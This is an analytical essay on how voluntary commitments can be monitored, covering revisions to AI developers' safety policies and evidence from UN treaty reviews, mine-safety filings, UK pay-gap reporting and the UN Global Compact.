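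A company can postpone a promise forever without breaking it if the promise has no deadline, as in the 2023 commitments. Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models every three months, and in October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late. The delay hardly mattered, but the deadline made the breach clear. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. At the same time, it admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, a more serious lapse that outsiders could not have detected by checking dates.

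The Seoul commitments set a February 2025 deadline for publishing safety frameworks. In early 2026, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, counted twelve companies with such frameworks, including Anthropic. By that count, at least four of the sixteen signatories still had none a year after the deadline, and the number is higher if some of the twelve never signed at Seoul. The count does not show how many signatories published on time. The deadline required little of Anthropic, which had published its first framework eight months before the Seoul summit.

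**Models that a company uses only internally** are the hardest to cover, because a promise that takes effect on release does not apply to an unreleased model, even if employees have been using it for months. The 2023 promises were narrow even for released models. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company whose models were slightly weaker than its rivals' had no obligations under it.

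Anthropic's version 3.0 covers internal models that the company deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and others that it determines pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. It must publish a discussion of such a model within 30 days of that determination. Williams and Freund welcomed this and knew of no other frontier developer that explained its decisions about internal models in a structured way. But only Anthropic can see when the 30 days begin. A firmer promise would require an executive to sign a statement every quarter on whether the company was using any model more capable than its best public one. If the statement were false, an auditor or employee with access to the company's records could then prove it.

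### When a company rewrites its promise

Even a precise promise is of limited use if the company can change it when it becomes expensive to keep. The best-documented case is Anthropic's policy, which began in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a given level of capability, the company had to have matching safeguards in place. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind.

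Anthropic's policy always had an exception, which at first applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any competitor was passing one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

Anthropic also narrowed one requirement just as it took effect. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3, a set of safeguards intended mainly to prevent the use of its models to make chemical or biological weapons, and to prevent theft of the models. On 14 May it amended a footnote to the ASL-3 security standard. The standard already didn't require protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the amendment extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic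 called the revision minor, but it was a substantial change for anyone worried about a skilled employee stealing the model weights.

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, went much further and removed the implied commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. Its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for persuading others to act. Politics in Washington had turned against regulation. And no company could meet the highest requirements alone. As an example of the last, it cited a report by RAND, a research institute, that found security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". The policy itself adds that if one developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

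In place of the old commitment, Anthropic promised to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. It also promised to publish risk reports every three to six months and a nonbinding "roadmap" of safety goals, on which it will grade itself. It still promises to delay development in two cases. The first is if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead but lacks a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The second is if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

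Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers consider the change a broken promise, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Williams and Freund at first disliked the change too. They thought a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable while defending a release would attract less attention. They also objected that Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was firmer than it was, and that other companies might now weaken theirs without offering anything in return.

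Williams and Freund eventually took a more favorable view of Anthropic's decision to drop the promise and explain why. They preferred this to keeping the promise and falling behind if Anthropic had to pause, or keeping it and using the exception, which would have tempted Anthropic to play down how much risk it was adding. Anthropic says it also considered defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but decided that this would betray the purpose of the policy. It would then have had a perfect record of complying with a shallow promise, like the orchestras in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's story that switched to easier music.

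OpenAI, by contrast, kept its requirements when it revised its safety framework in April 2025, but added a clause that allows it to adjust them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The clause resembles the exception in Anthropic's second version. It helps reviewers because OpenAI would break its promise if it lowered its safeguards without saying so. However, OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold, and one careless competitor could loosen the promises of every company with such a clause.

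A company changes a commitment honestly if it announces the change before departing from the old promise and says plainly what it is withdrawing. Anthropic's change in February 2026 meets the first condition if its account is right. It said that it was acting before its models reached the higher levels, and that it had not yet faced a choice between pausing and falling behind. But only Anthropic was judging whether its models had reached those levels, and two weeks earlier it had called such judgments uncomfortably subjective. The record on plainness is mixed. The announcement explains the reasoning at length but never uses the word "pause". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was more direct in a separate post quoted by Williams and Freund, where he called the move away from pausing the biggest change in the new version.

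A company can be honest in this sense and still abandon its promise. In the cost account of why companies keep promises, a company compares *c*, the cost of keeping the promise, with *pL*, the expected loss from secretly breaking it. It can also publicly withdraw or rewrite the promise, at a cost *r* in bad publicity and lost trust. The company keeps its promise only if *c* is smaller than both *pL* and *r*. If *c* is $40 million, *pL* is $50 million and *r* is $15 million, the company will rewrite the promise rather than secretly break it. Better monitoring raises *pL* but not *r*, so it may lead companies to rewrite more promises rather than keep more of them.

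A drafter can raise *r* a little by requiring advance notice of changes. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so a change can take effect without advance notice. If the policy required 60 days' notice and the old promise still applied during that time, the company could not escape a requirement in the week it became inconvenient. Reviewers would also have time to ask whether any model had already crossed the old threshold.

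### Six indicators for one promise

The accord's promise to hire an auditor leaves a drafter much to add. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. The September text gave the auditor the narrower job of judging whether the company's controls work. A company could contract for either job, or for a small part of one, and say it had kept its promise.

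The indicators below could be used to check whether the promise was kept. The first date comes from the companies' agreement with the White House, and the others are proposals.

| Indicator | Date | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The company has signed a contract with a named auditor | 31 December 2026 | Dated statements from both the company and the auditor |
| The auditor has no financial interest in the company apart from its fee | 31 December 2026 | A signed declaration from the auditor |
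| The contract covers every control the accord lists, including for models used only internally | 31 January 2027 | The published scope of the audit, set beside the company's minimum standards |
| The auditor has begun work and received the records it asked for | 31 March 2027 | A statement from the auditor listing any records the company refused |
| The auditor has given its conclusions to the board committee | 30 June 2027 | The auditor's confirmation of the date, and the committee's minutes |
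| The public can read the main conclusions and the company's reply | 31 July 2027 | A summary that the auditor has approved, with reasons for anything left out |

Most of these indicators rely on evidence from the auditor, because a company's announcement that it has hired one is only a self-report. The second is based on Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers, which bar a reviewing organization from having any financial interest in the company. The third is dated to the day the companies' minimum standards are due. It refers to internal models because the accord requires controls during training as well as after release.

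The accord the companies signed supports some indicators more firmly than others. It requires an independent auditor who reports to a board committee, but it does not require publication. A company that misses the last indicator has therefore not broken the accord, though it has broken a promise if it adopted the list.

Reviewers should also record each indicator as met, missed or not shown. Wang and colleagues scored indicators only as yes or no, so a silent company got the same zero as a negligent one. Suppose that a company announces on 30 December that it has engaged "a leading firm" but refuses to name it. The reviewer should record the first indicator as "not shown", then ask for the name and publish the company's answer. If the firm turns out to have signed on 12 January, the verdict becomes "missed", and the company has also made a false announcement, which is worse than openly missing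 the deadline.

If a company employed an outside evaluator before the accord, the reviewer should record the date of the original contract and count the contract only if its terms now cover the accord's controls.

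## Regular reports to an expert committee

In January 1970, Niger submitted a report on racial discrimination, the first from any state to a United Nations human rights treaty committee. The UN now has nine core human rights treaties, each with its own committee of independent experts. Through 2017, the committees received an average of 129 reports a year. The committees cannot penalize governments, so their records offer decades of evidence on whether questions and recommendations alone change how governments behave.

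### One cycle, from report to report

A state that joins the Convention Against Torture must submit a report within a year and another at least every four years. The report describes the laws, court decisions and administrative measures the state is using to carry out the treaty. It goes to a committee of ten experts, whom the member states nominate and elect for renewable four-year terms. Creamer and Simmons (2020), in *The Proof is in the Process*, describe the next steps, which are similar under the other treaties.

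Shadow reports come from local groups, international organizations such as Amnesty International, and the state's human rights institution, if it has one. Such an institution is usually a public body independent of the government. The UN has posted shadow reports online since about 2007. Committee members use them to prepare questions and often rely on them when writing recommendations.

Committees increasingly send the state a list of questions before it writes a report, and the answers then count as the report. This reduces paperwork and lets the reviewers choose the subjects, which makes it harder for a government to write at length about police training and leave out prisons.

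The government then sends a delegation to Geneva for two or three sessions of three hours each. The delegation makes an opening statement and the committee acknowledges any progress. One or more members who have studied the country in depth raise missing information, conflicts between national law and the treaty, and earlier recommendations on which they see no progress. Other members then ask their own questions. When Uruguay appeared before the torture committee in 1996, one member called its two-year sentence for abuse of authority "insufficient". Another pointed out that Uruguay's penal code let officials plead that they had obeyed orders, a defence the convention forbids, and asked the delegation to comment. Officials answer on the spot or promise to reply in writing.

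Finally, the committee publishes "concluding observations", which list specific reforms the government should make. The government's next report should describe what it did about them.

The committee on civil and political rights could not take this last step until the end of the Cold War. When it debated in 1980 whether to assess individual states, most members were in favor, but a minority supported East Germany's view that this would interfere in states' internal affairs. A group of members coordinated by the Soviet Union blocked such assessments throughout the 1980s, so a government could answer hours of questions without receiving a written assessment.

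### What the committee cannot do

A committee cannot fine a state, expel it from the treaty or make it submit a report. Most commentators agree that its recommendations are not legally binding. *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights* (Creamer and Simmons 2015) points out that it also has limited means of checking what a government tells it. Governments presumably know this. To test a state's report, members compare it with shadow reports, US State Department accounts and the findings of other UN bodies, and ask the delegation to explain any discrepancies.

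Shadow reports work in human rights because many people have some of the evidence. Former prisoners, their families, doctors and lawyers all know something about what happens in a police station, and a local organization can collect their accounts. Far fewer people know what a frontier AI developer's unreleased model did in testing, and nearly all of them work for the company or under contract to it. An expert panel that copied the UN's procedure would get good shadow reports about released models, which anyone can test, and very few about unreleased ones.

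### Measuring the effect of review

Unlike Hathaway and Fariss, Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, tried to separate the effect of review from the effect of joining a treaty. They looked only at the 154 states that had joined the Convention Against Torture, using data from 1988 to 2014, and asked whether states that went through more reviews later treated people better. By 2014, 53 of the states had completed three or more review cycles, while some had never reported.

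Comparing states that report with states that don't would be misleading, because the two groups differ in other ways. Suppose that ten states have capable justice ministries and ten do not. The capable ones score 1 for respecting rights, the others score 0, and review has no effect on any state's score. Eight of the capable states report and go through review, but only two of the others do. The reviewed states then average 0.8 and the unreviewed states 0.2, so review looks very effective.

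To correct for this, a researcher can weight each state by one divided by its probability of being in the group it ended up in, reviewed or unreviewed. A capable state had an 80 percent chance of review, so each of the eight reviewed capable states counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25 states. Each of the two reviewed states with weak ministries counts as 1/0.2, or 5. After weighting, the reviewed and unreviewed groups each represent ten capable states and ten weak ones. Both groups average 0.5, so the false effect disappears.

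Creamer and Simmons had to do this for every year, because one review can affect the next. A first review might persuade a government to set up a human rights institution, which then improves the prisons and also makes a second review more likely. If a researcher holds the institution constant, part of the first review's benefit vanishes from the results. If she ignores it, the second review gets credit for the institution's work. Weighting avoids both errors. If *q* is the estimated probability of what a state did in a given year, whether that was going through review or not, the weight for its whole history up to year *t* is

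1 / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₜ)

They used a version of this formula that keeps most weights close to 1, so that a few states with unusual histories could not dominate the results. They estimated *q* using each state's wealth, population, democracy, economic transparency, recent political transitions, treaty memberships, number of neighbors that reported, earlier reviews and previous human rights score.

The outcome was Fariss's corrected measure of respect for human rights, called the Protection Score, two years after the review. Zero is the average for all countries and years, and one point is one standard deviation. If scores followed a bell curve, about two-thirds would lie between −1 and 1, and a gain of 0.235 would lift an average country to about the 59th percentile. The score covers killings, disappearances and arbitrary detention as well as torture, so it can rise without any change in how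 a country's police question suspects.

| On the Protection Score scale | Points |
|---|---|
| Going through a single review | 0.150 |
| Each additional review | 0.235 |
| Ukraine's gain from 2004 to 2005, after the Orange Revolution | 0.185 |
| Argentina's gain from 2004 to 2005, as its new president purged the police and army leadership | 0.267 |
| Hidden advantage of reviewed states that would make the result for additional reviews fail the usual 5 percent test of significance | 0.10 |
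| Larger hidden advantage at which it would still pass a looser 10 percent test | 0.16 |

The effect of a single review was barely distinguishable from zero, and in some versions of the model it could have been due to chance. The effect of each additional review was clearer (p < 0.01). Creamer and Simmons had expected this, because a committee's recommendations become more specific with each review, and backing out becomes more embarrassing once a government has repeated its promise in public. The model gives one figure for all additional reviews, so we can't tell from it whether the fifth helps as much as the second.

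### How much hidden bias would overturn the result

The weights correct only for measured differences. For example, a justice minister determined to stop torture may both file the report on time and discipline the police, but that determination isn't in the data. Creamer and Simmons therefore calculated how large such a hidden advantage would have to be to undermine their result. They assumed that reviewed states would have scored α points higher than the others even without review, for reasons missing from the model, and repeated the estimate for different values of α. The effect of an additional review stayed significant at the 5 percent level until α reached 0.1, and was still significant at the 10 percent level when α was 0.16. The best estimate was still positive at both values, but chance had become a more plausible explanation.

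A hidden advantage of 0.1 is a little over half of what Ukraine gained in the year after its revolution. A difference that large between two groups of countries is substantial but conceivable, especially since the model already had to account for large differences in wealth and government. The result is more robust than most in the treaty debate, but it isn't proof.

States that never reported began with better average scores than states that did, but states with at least a moderate record of reporting later overtook them. This rules out the simplest selection effect, in which only governments with little to hide agree to report. However, the governments that reported may already have been about to improve, and states that start lower have more room to rise. New democracies give some reason to suspect the first explanation. They are less likely than other states to report, but their reports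 are unusually frank, and Creamer and Simmons suspect that they wait until they are ready for the political consequences. If governments that are ready to report are also ready to reform, some of the reform would have happened anyway. The model includes recent transitions to democracy, but it has no measure of readiness.

The study does well on most questions in the checklist for claims about monitoring. It measures conduct in a way that allows for stricter monitors, and it compares members that went through review with members that did not. It gets only a middling grade because the members that chose to report may differ from those that did not.

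Creamer and Simmons (2018) had earlier applied a similar approach to the UN treaty on discrimination against women. In *The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights*, they found that reporting and review had a significant positive effect there too, and that the effect accumulated over time. This makes it less likely that the torture result is specific to one committee or one set of scores. But the two results could share the same bias, because the same two researchers did both studies and a government ready to reform its prisons may also be ready to reform its laws on women.

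### Four ways that questions might change conduct

Creamer and Simmons later looked for processes through which a committee's review in Geneva could affect how a country treats its prisoners. They examined elite socialization, learning, domestic mobilization and law development. They checked whether the conditions for each were present, but did not test whether any of them caused improvements.

In **elite socialization**, officials who deal with the experts gradually adopt their standards, much as Koh's account of persuasion predicts. Creamer and Simmons read records of committee sessions with Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay, and found that members' tone was deferential during the Cold War, sometimes confrontational in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and mostly technical by the 2010s. They also scored every state report submitted under four of the treaties on how candid it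 was about shortcomings and how well it responded to earlier recommendations. Both scores generally rose over time, although candor under two of the treaties leveled off or slipped in later years. The scores can't show whether officials came to believe in the standards or learned what kind of report pleases a committee.

**Learning** can help a government that already wants to stop abuse but doesn't know how. A member of the torture committee suggested electronic bracelets and community service to Colombia, which was holding too many people before trial. Another advised Mexico to use video recordings and GPS equipment so that nobody could falsify its detention records. States have also begun to collect more data. In 1990, fewer than one in ten reports to the committee on civil and political rights contained statistics on outcomes, and the share rose steadily from about 1995 to 2005.

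The evidence that governments apply these lessons is weaker. Creamer and Simmons surveyed 26 current and former committee members, and 70 percent agreed that reporting helped them learn about common problems and good practices, but the respondents were reviewers, not officials of the governments under review. Jasper Krommendijk interviewed officials in the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland and concluded that they were generally unwilling to learn much from the process. These are rich democracies that may think they have little to learn. Leading AI developers may feel the same about an outside panel, particularly if its members know less than the developers' own staff about controlling the newest models.

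In **law development**, courts use the committees' recommendations and give them a force that the committees lack. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the states that accept its jurisdiction, often cites them. After 107 suspected gang members died in a Honduran prison, it drew on recommendations from three UN committees when it ordered Honduras to change its law on unlawful association. The European Court of Human Rights also cites the committees to interpret its own convention. An expert panel for AI could gain influence in the same way if judges or legislators later used its published findings to decide what a careful developer should have done.

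**Domestic mobilization is** the mechanism for which they had the most detailed evidence. It works through activists, journalists and opposition politicians who never meet the committee but can use the facts, list of demands and date that a review produces.

### Shadow reports, newspapers and legislatures

The torture committee typically received more than five shadow reports for each state report between 2007 and 2014, according to *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* Local groups sent more than international organizations did in all but two of those years. After Ecuador submitted its 2009 report, for example, a local foundation for victims of violence contradicted the government's account of how it treated detainees, and the committee addressed the discrepancy in its 2010 observations.

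Shadow reports were rare where there was little torture and more common where it was a regular problem, but local groups were much more reluctant to write them where governments tortured systematically. A panel reviewing AI developers should therefore be careful about treating silence as good news. A company's staff might submit no shadow reports because they have no complaints, or because they have signed strict confidentiality agreements and fear for their jobs.

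To measure press attention, Creamer and Simmons searched the three largest newspapers in each of fifteen Latin American countries. Articles about the torture convention and its committee peaked in the year of a review and were still more common the following year than before the review. Venezuela reported only sporadically, and its press barely mentioned the committee until the country's 2014 review, when 25 articles appeared. Coverage was much lighter in Brazil, Ecuador, Peru and Bolivia, largely because those states were reviewed less often. Even the higher totals are modest for three national newspapers over a year, and the pattern shows only that reviews attract attention. The researchers chose Latin America because it had active civil society groups and a fairly free press, so the same reviews might attract less notice elsewhere.

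The most detailed evidence of what a recommendation can do comes from Chile's legislature. In May 2009 the committee's first recommendation to Chile was to bring its legal definition of torture into line with the convention, which Chilean groups had also asked for. In September President Michelle Bachelet proposed a law to do so and cited the recommendation, but the bill never left the lower house. Ten left-wing deputies introduced another in 2014, again citing the committee. That bill stalled in the Senate in 2016 over an article that would have ruled out pardons, amnesties and time limits for prosecuting torture. Chile enacted a law against torture that November, seven years after the recommendation.

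The committee gave legislators who already wanted that law an authoritative text to quote, though it did not write the law or supply the votes for it. The text was still useful five years later, when a different group of deputies took up the cause. This is a reason to publish recommendations even when the recipient is sure to ignore them. The timing is less encouraging for AI, because many generations of models would come and go in seven years.

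Creamer and Simmons expect mobilization to do little in stable autocracies, where the danger of protesting outweighs what people can gain from a report. AI developers resemble autocracies in one respect, since their users and most of their staff cannot vote out the chief executive. But the companies in the White House accord operate in a country with a free press, an elected legislature and rival firms that would welcome their customers and engineers. All of these could act on an unfavorable review.

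### Late reports, evasive reports and overloaded committees

The system's failures begin before the review in Geneva, because many states report late or not at all. In June 2011 the Convention Against Torture had 147 parties. Thirty of them (20 percent) had not submitted even their first report, and Somalia's was twenty years late. According to *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights*, 122 parties (83 percent) had between one and five later reports overdue, including some of those thirty and a few that had the committee's permission to report later. The convention had the worst reporting record among the UN's treaties on specific subjects such as racial discrimination and children's rights.

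Creamer and Simmons conclude that states report late mainly because they lack capacity. Wealthier states reported more reliably, as did those with a national human rights institution and those whose neighbors reported. States with poor human rights records were no more likely than others to avoid reporting, and autocracies were no more likely than democracies, so most of the lateness does not look like an attempt to hide abuses. States that had joined more treaties were more likely to file, which is evidence against the popular explanation that states are tired of reporting. Google and OpenAI could hardly claim to lack capacity, so a missing report from a large AI developer would be more suspicious than one from Somalia. The influence of neighbors may carry over better to AI companies, because a company that sees its five fellow signatories file on time has a stronger reason to file too.

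Autocracies report about as often as democracies but tend to admit much less. A government can also be evasive without lying, as the United States has been when it filled reports with long extracts from its laws and policies instead of describing what its officials do. An AI developer could likewise quote its safety framework instead of describing what its staff do. Creamer and Simmons argue that the process can help even when the report is evasive, because shadow reports and questioning supply what it leaves out. This is reasonable where outsiders have independent information, but shadow reports and questioning offer little help with a company's internal test results.

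Companies have written empty reports too. A 2010 American law required firms to disclose whether their minerals came from mines that armed groups controlled in the Congo, and in most early reports, firms said they could not tell. Over time, some firms began to trace their supplies, whole industries developed shared tracing methods, and auditors learned to certify sources. Reporting had exposed the firms' ignorance, which some of them were able to fix. But the law required these firms to report, and a firm that had only promised to might have stopped after the first year.

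The committees are also short of time and money. Their members are unpaid, and many have had other jobs that could compromise their independence. Almost half of those elected by 2000 had been government employees. As more states joined the treaties, the committees' workload grew faster than their resources, and they sometimes took more than a year to respond to a report. The UN General Assembly cut the budget in the late 2010s. By 2019 the system was in a financial crisis, and the UN at one point considered canceling meetings. The children's rights committee had already stopped following up on its recommendations because it could not afford to. Both statistical studies rely largely on records from before these cuts, when the committees still met on schedule. If the benefit comes from repeated reviews, canceling a session would also weaken the effect of the other sessions.

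### Choices for a designer

The results for repeated reviews support a fixed cycle, since a panel that examines each company once and then disbands would be relying on the weaker of the two estimates. When the Geneva Academy, a Swiss research institute, suggested reviewing each state under all its treaties together every seven or eight years, Creamer and Simmons objected that governments, journalists and activists would lose interest in between. Even the torture convention's four-year interval would be much too long for AI, since none of the models the White House accord covers existed four years before it. But nobody knows how short the cycle can be without losing the benefit. A panel that met every month would soon complete dozens of reviews, but the company would have little time to change anything between them and the press would stop covering them.

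The panel should also **hold the review even when no report arrives**. Otherwise a government can avoid questions, recommendations and newspaper coverage by sending nothing, which is roughly what happened in Venezuela before 2014. Some UN committees have begun to consider shadow reports on states that fail to submit their own. For an AI developer, the panel could announce the date in advance, invite evidence from outsiders and ask its questions even if nobody from the company attends. The company would then have to choose between giving its own account and letting its critics give the only one.

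**Public sessions** can make executives less candid, because they will be careful about what they admit in front of reporters. The committees try to limit this problem by being courteous. Felice Gaer, a longtime member of the torture committee, argued that dialogue had achieved more than the confrontations of the UN's former Human Rights Commission. Some governments still find the sessions unpleasant. Spain described a "frustrated feeling of not having been heard", and a group of small states compared the process to appearing in court. An AI panel would have to keep some subjects private, such as how a company protects its model weights, but it could still publish its questions and state whether it was satisfied with the answers.

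The choice of delegates affects how much a session can achieve. Creamer and Simmons want fewer diplomats and more of the officials who run prisons and police forces, since those officials can apply what they hear. The equivalent for an AI company would be to send the people who build its test environments and monitor its models, along with an executive who can commit the company to a change. Lawyers and public relations staff would answer more smoothly but bring fewer lessons back to the company.

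**Follow-up** is the easiest part to neglect, as the children's rights committee shows. Each UN review is supposed to begin with the previous recommendations, which connects the separate reviews into one record. A panel with limited money would do better to make five specific recommendations and check all of them the next time than to make fifty and check none. If it tells a developer to disconnect its test environments from the internet, it should begin the next session by asking whether the company has done so, and ask for the date and the evidence.

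Creamer and Simmons also advise committees not to grade states. They worry that governments would concentrate on avoiding a low grade and stop listening to the experts. A panel could still record whether a company had met each part of its promise, missed it, or failed to provide enough evidence to tell, because those are findings of fact about separate obligations. Combining them into a single score would encourage the company to meet the easy obligations first.

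## Published company reports and scorecards

Publication is the simplest kind of monitoring, because it needs no expert panel or questioning session. A company publishes a figure or a report, and any pressure to improve comes from readers, who might sell its shares, turn down its job offers or write an unflattering article. Studies of mine safety, pay gaps and corporate responsibility have found that this pressure only sometimes changes conduct. Much depends on whether companies can fake their figures, and whether readers can compare companies and act on what they read.

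### Mine safety records in financial filings

After a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010, Congress added a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. The section required mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, to include their safety records in those reports. American companies among them also had to file a notice within four business days of receiving an "imminent danger order", which inspectors issue for especially serious hazards.

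The law revealed no new information, because the federal mine inspectorate had posted inspections, violations and injuries online since 2000, typically within a day. But its website ranked about 54,500th among American sites. Readers also had to work out which subsidiary owned which mine, and the average company that the law covered owned about 24 mines.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, could therefore study what happens when old information reaches more people. They compared mines whose owners had to file with mines whose owners did not, and found fewer safety citations and injuries in the first group after the law took effect. An earlier version, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (2016), gives the size of the change and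 covers 151 companies from 2002 to 2013, with 2,726 mines in the filing group and 23,533 in the other.

The researchers used difference-in-differences, with a separate term for every mine and every year. In their preferred model, the coefficient for filing was −0.113 on a logarithmic scale, which means citations per inspection hour fell by about 11 percent relative to the other mines. Injuries fell by 13 percent. Labor productivity in the coal mines also dropped, at a cost of about 0.9 percent of revenue.

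Inspectors may have become more lenient once severe citations had to appear in financial reports. Restaurant hygiene inspectors gave more scores just above the cutoffs when their grades became public. If mine inspectors had been downgrading severe citations, Christensen and colleagues would have expected a rise in the milder ones that companies did not have to report, but they found none. The fall in injuries also suggests that the mines became safer. Public anger over the disaster might explain the improvement instead, but the two groups of mines had followed similar trends for a decade and had responded similarly to a mine safety law passed after fatal accidents in 2006.

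A company's share price fell by 0.41 percent on average after it reported an imminent danger order in a filing. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when an order appeared in a filing as when it appeared only on the inspectorate's website. Senior managers also had to certify the filings every quarter, which made it harder for them to claim not to know their company's safety record.

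This is strong evidence that visibility matters, but it comes from mining, an industry with extensive enforcement. Inspectors visited every underground mine at least four times a year, the inspectorate imposed more than $152 million in fines in 2011, and a violation could lead to a mine's closure. The filings added publicity to those penalties. Government inspectors wrote the citations that the filings reported, so a company could not improve its record by describing its violations more favorably.

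### Pay gaps at British firms

Since 2018, firms in Great Britain with at least 250 employees have had to publish the difference between men's and women's average hourly pay, the difference in their bonuses, and the share of women in each quarter of the pay scale. The figures appear on the firm's own website and on a government one. The rule covers about 10,500 firms.

*Pay Transparency and Gender Equality* (Blundell, Duchini and colleagues, 2024) compares firms with slightly more than 250 employees to firms with slightly fewer. It groups the firms by their size in 2015, before any had a reason to stay below the reporting threshold, and follows their employees' pay from 2013 to 2021. Publication narrowed the gender pay gap, originally £2.60 an hour, by about 49 pence, or 19 percent.

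The gap narrowed because men's pay grew more slowly, through smaller bonus increases and fewer promotions, not because the policy raised women's wages. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Mandatory Gender Pay Gap Disclosure in the UK* (2021) explains that the published figures also do not show whether men and women earn the same for similar work. An airline with mostly male pilots and mostly female cabin crew can have a wide gap even if it pays everyone in the same job equally.

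The improvement shows up only in comparison with firms that did not have to publish. In the publishing firms' own reports, the average median gap was 12 percent in the first year and stayed between 12 and 13 percent afterwards. The effect may not extend to much larger firms.

Reputation is a plausible reason for the change. In YouGov surveys, women and employees rated firms with wider gaps lower, and firms that had spent more on advertising before the policy seemed to narrow their gaps most. Blundell and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. Austria offers some further support, since a law there under which firms showed pay data only to their own employees had no measurable effect on the gap, although a similar Danish law did slow men's wage growth.

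Firms face no penalty for a wide pay gap or for failing to narrow it. But the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the rule, can seek court orders and unlimited fines against firms that fail to publish, and by 2020 it considered that every firm had complied. Few firms publish without this threat. Only 3 percent of 855 organizations surveyed before the law had made their pay gap public, and fewer than 600 of the firms below the threshold, or less than 0.1 percent, now do so each year.

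### Progress reports to the UN Global Compact

The UN Global Compact, which began in 2000, is closer to the AI industry's promises because companies join it by choice. A chief executive signs a letter supporting its principles on human rights, labor, the environment and, since 2004, corruption, and the company then sends an annual progress report. The Compact does not verify the report. It used to remove a company from its list of members after four years without a report, and later shortened the limit to two years.

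John Ruggie, the intellectual architect of the UN Global Compact, described it as a learning forum in which good practices would drive out bad ones through dialogue and competition. Its founders chose this design deliberately, so it is a fairly direct test of whether persuasion can make companies keep promises.

Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, tested it on 2,950 American firms from 2000 to 2010. They used ratings in which analysts gave each firm a point for each listed strength, such as a recycling program or a human rights policy, and a point for each listed concern, such as hazardous waste or labor abuses by suppliers. Most strengths cost little to acquire, while concerns are expensive to remove. Earlier research had found that the environmental concerns correlated with actual pollution, but the strengths did not.

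After joining, members gained 1.1 more strengths (policies and programs) than nonmembers over the same period, but also 0.5 more concerns (serious problems). The firms that joined already had more of both, which suggests that some joined to repair their reputations. Berliner and Prakash found the same changes after joining when they matched each member with similar firms, and when they used the Compact's popularity in a firm's industry to separate the effect of joining from the firm's reasons for joining.

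But only 42 of the firms were members, so a few companies could have influenced the result. Joining might also attract critics who uncover problems that already existed. Berliner and Prakash tried to allow for this and still found more concerns among members, but the model they used could not account for lasting differences between firms. The study is better evidence that the Compact failed to improve costly conduct than that it made conduct worse.

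Thrall (2021) found a benefit that those ratings would not measure. Compact members were significantly more likely than other firms to respond publicly when civil society groups accused them of human rights abuses. A member that responds may still be doing harm, but discussing the accusation in public has some value in a system meant to produce honest commitments.

### Why publication worked in two of the cases

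| | Mine safety filings | UK pay gap figures | Global Compact reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Comparable?** | Yes, every company reports the same kinds of violation | Yes, with the same formulas, though firms have different mixes of jobs | No, each company chooses what to measure |
| **Hard to fake?** | Yes, inspectors write the citations | Partly, since firms calculate the figures from their own payrolls | No, nobody checks |
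| **Who can act on it?** | Investors and the managers who certify the report | Staff, job applicants, customers and the press | Activists, if they find the evidence themselves |
| **Penalty for not publishing** | Yes, under securities law | Court orders and unlimited fines | Removal from the list |
| **Penalty for a bad result** | Fines and mine closures | None | None |
| **Measured change** | 11 percent fewer citations, 13 percent fewer injuries | 19 percent of the gap closed | More strengths and more concerns |

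The British case is the best evidence that publicity can change conduct without a penalty for bad results, but almost nobody published until the law required it. A legal duty to publish can therefore do much to change conduct, even when the conduct itself stays voluntary. Three cases cannot show which of the differences in the table matters most, because the programs with comparable figures were also the compulsory ones.

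The pay figures were crude but easy to use. A newspaper could rank thousands of firms by one percentage and name the worst, and several did. Readers can't rank progress reports this way when one company describes a recycling scheme and another its anti-corruption training. Even with a common formula, some British firms at first reported their bonus gap in pounds instead of as the percentage the government wanted, so designers of a reporting scheme should expect mistakes in the first year.

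### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The main international system of self-reporting for AI developers resembles the Global Compact more than the mine filings. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs it at the request of the G7. It began on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and lets organizations describe how they follow the eleven actions in the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI.

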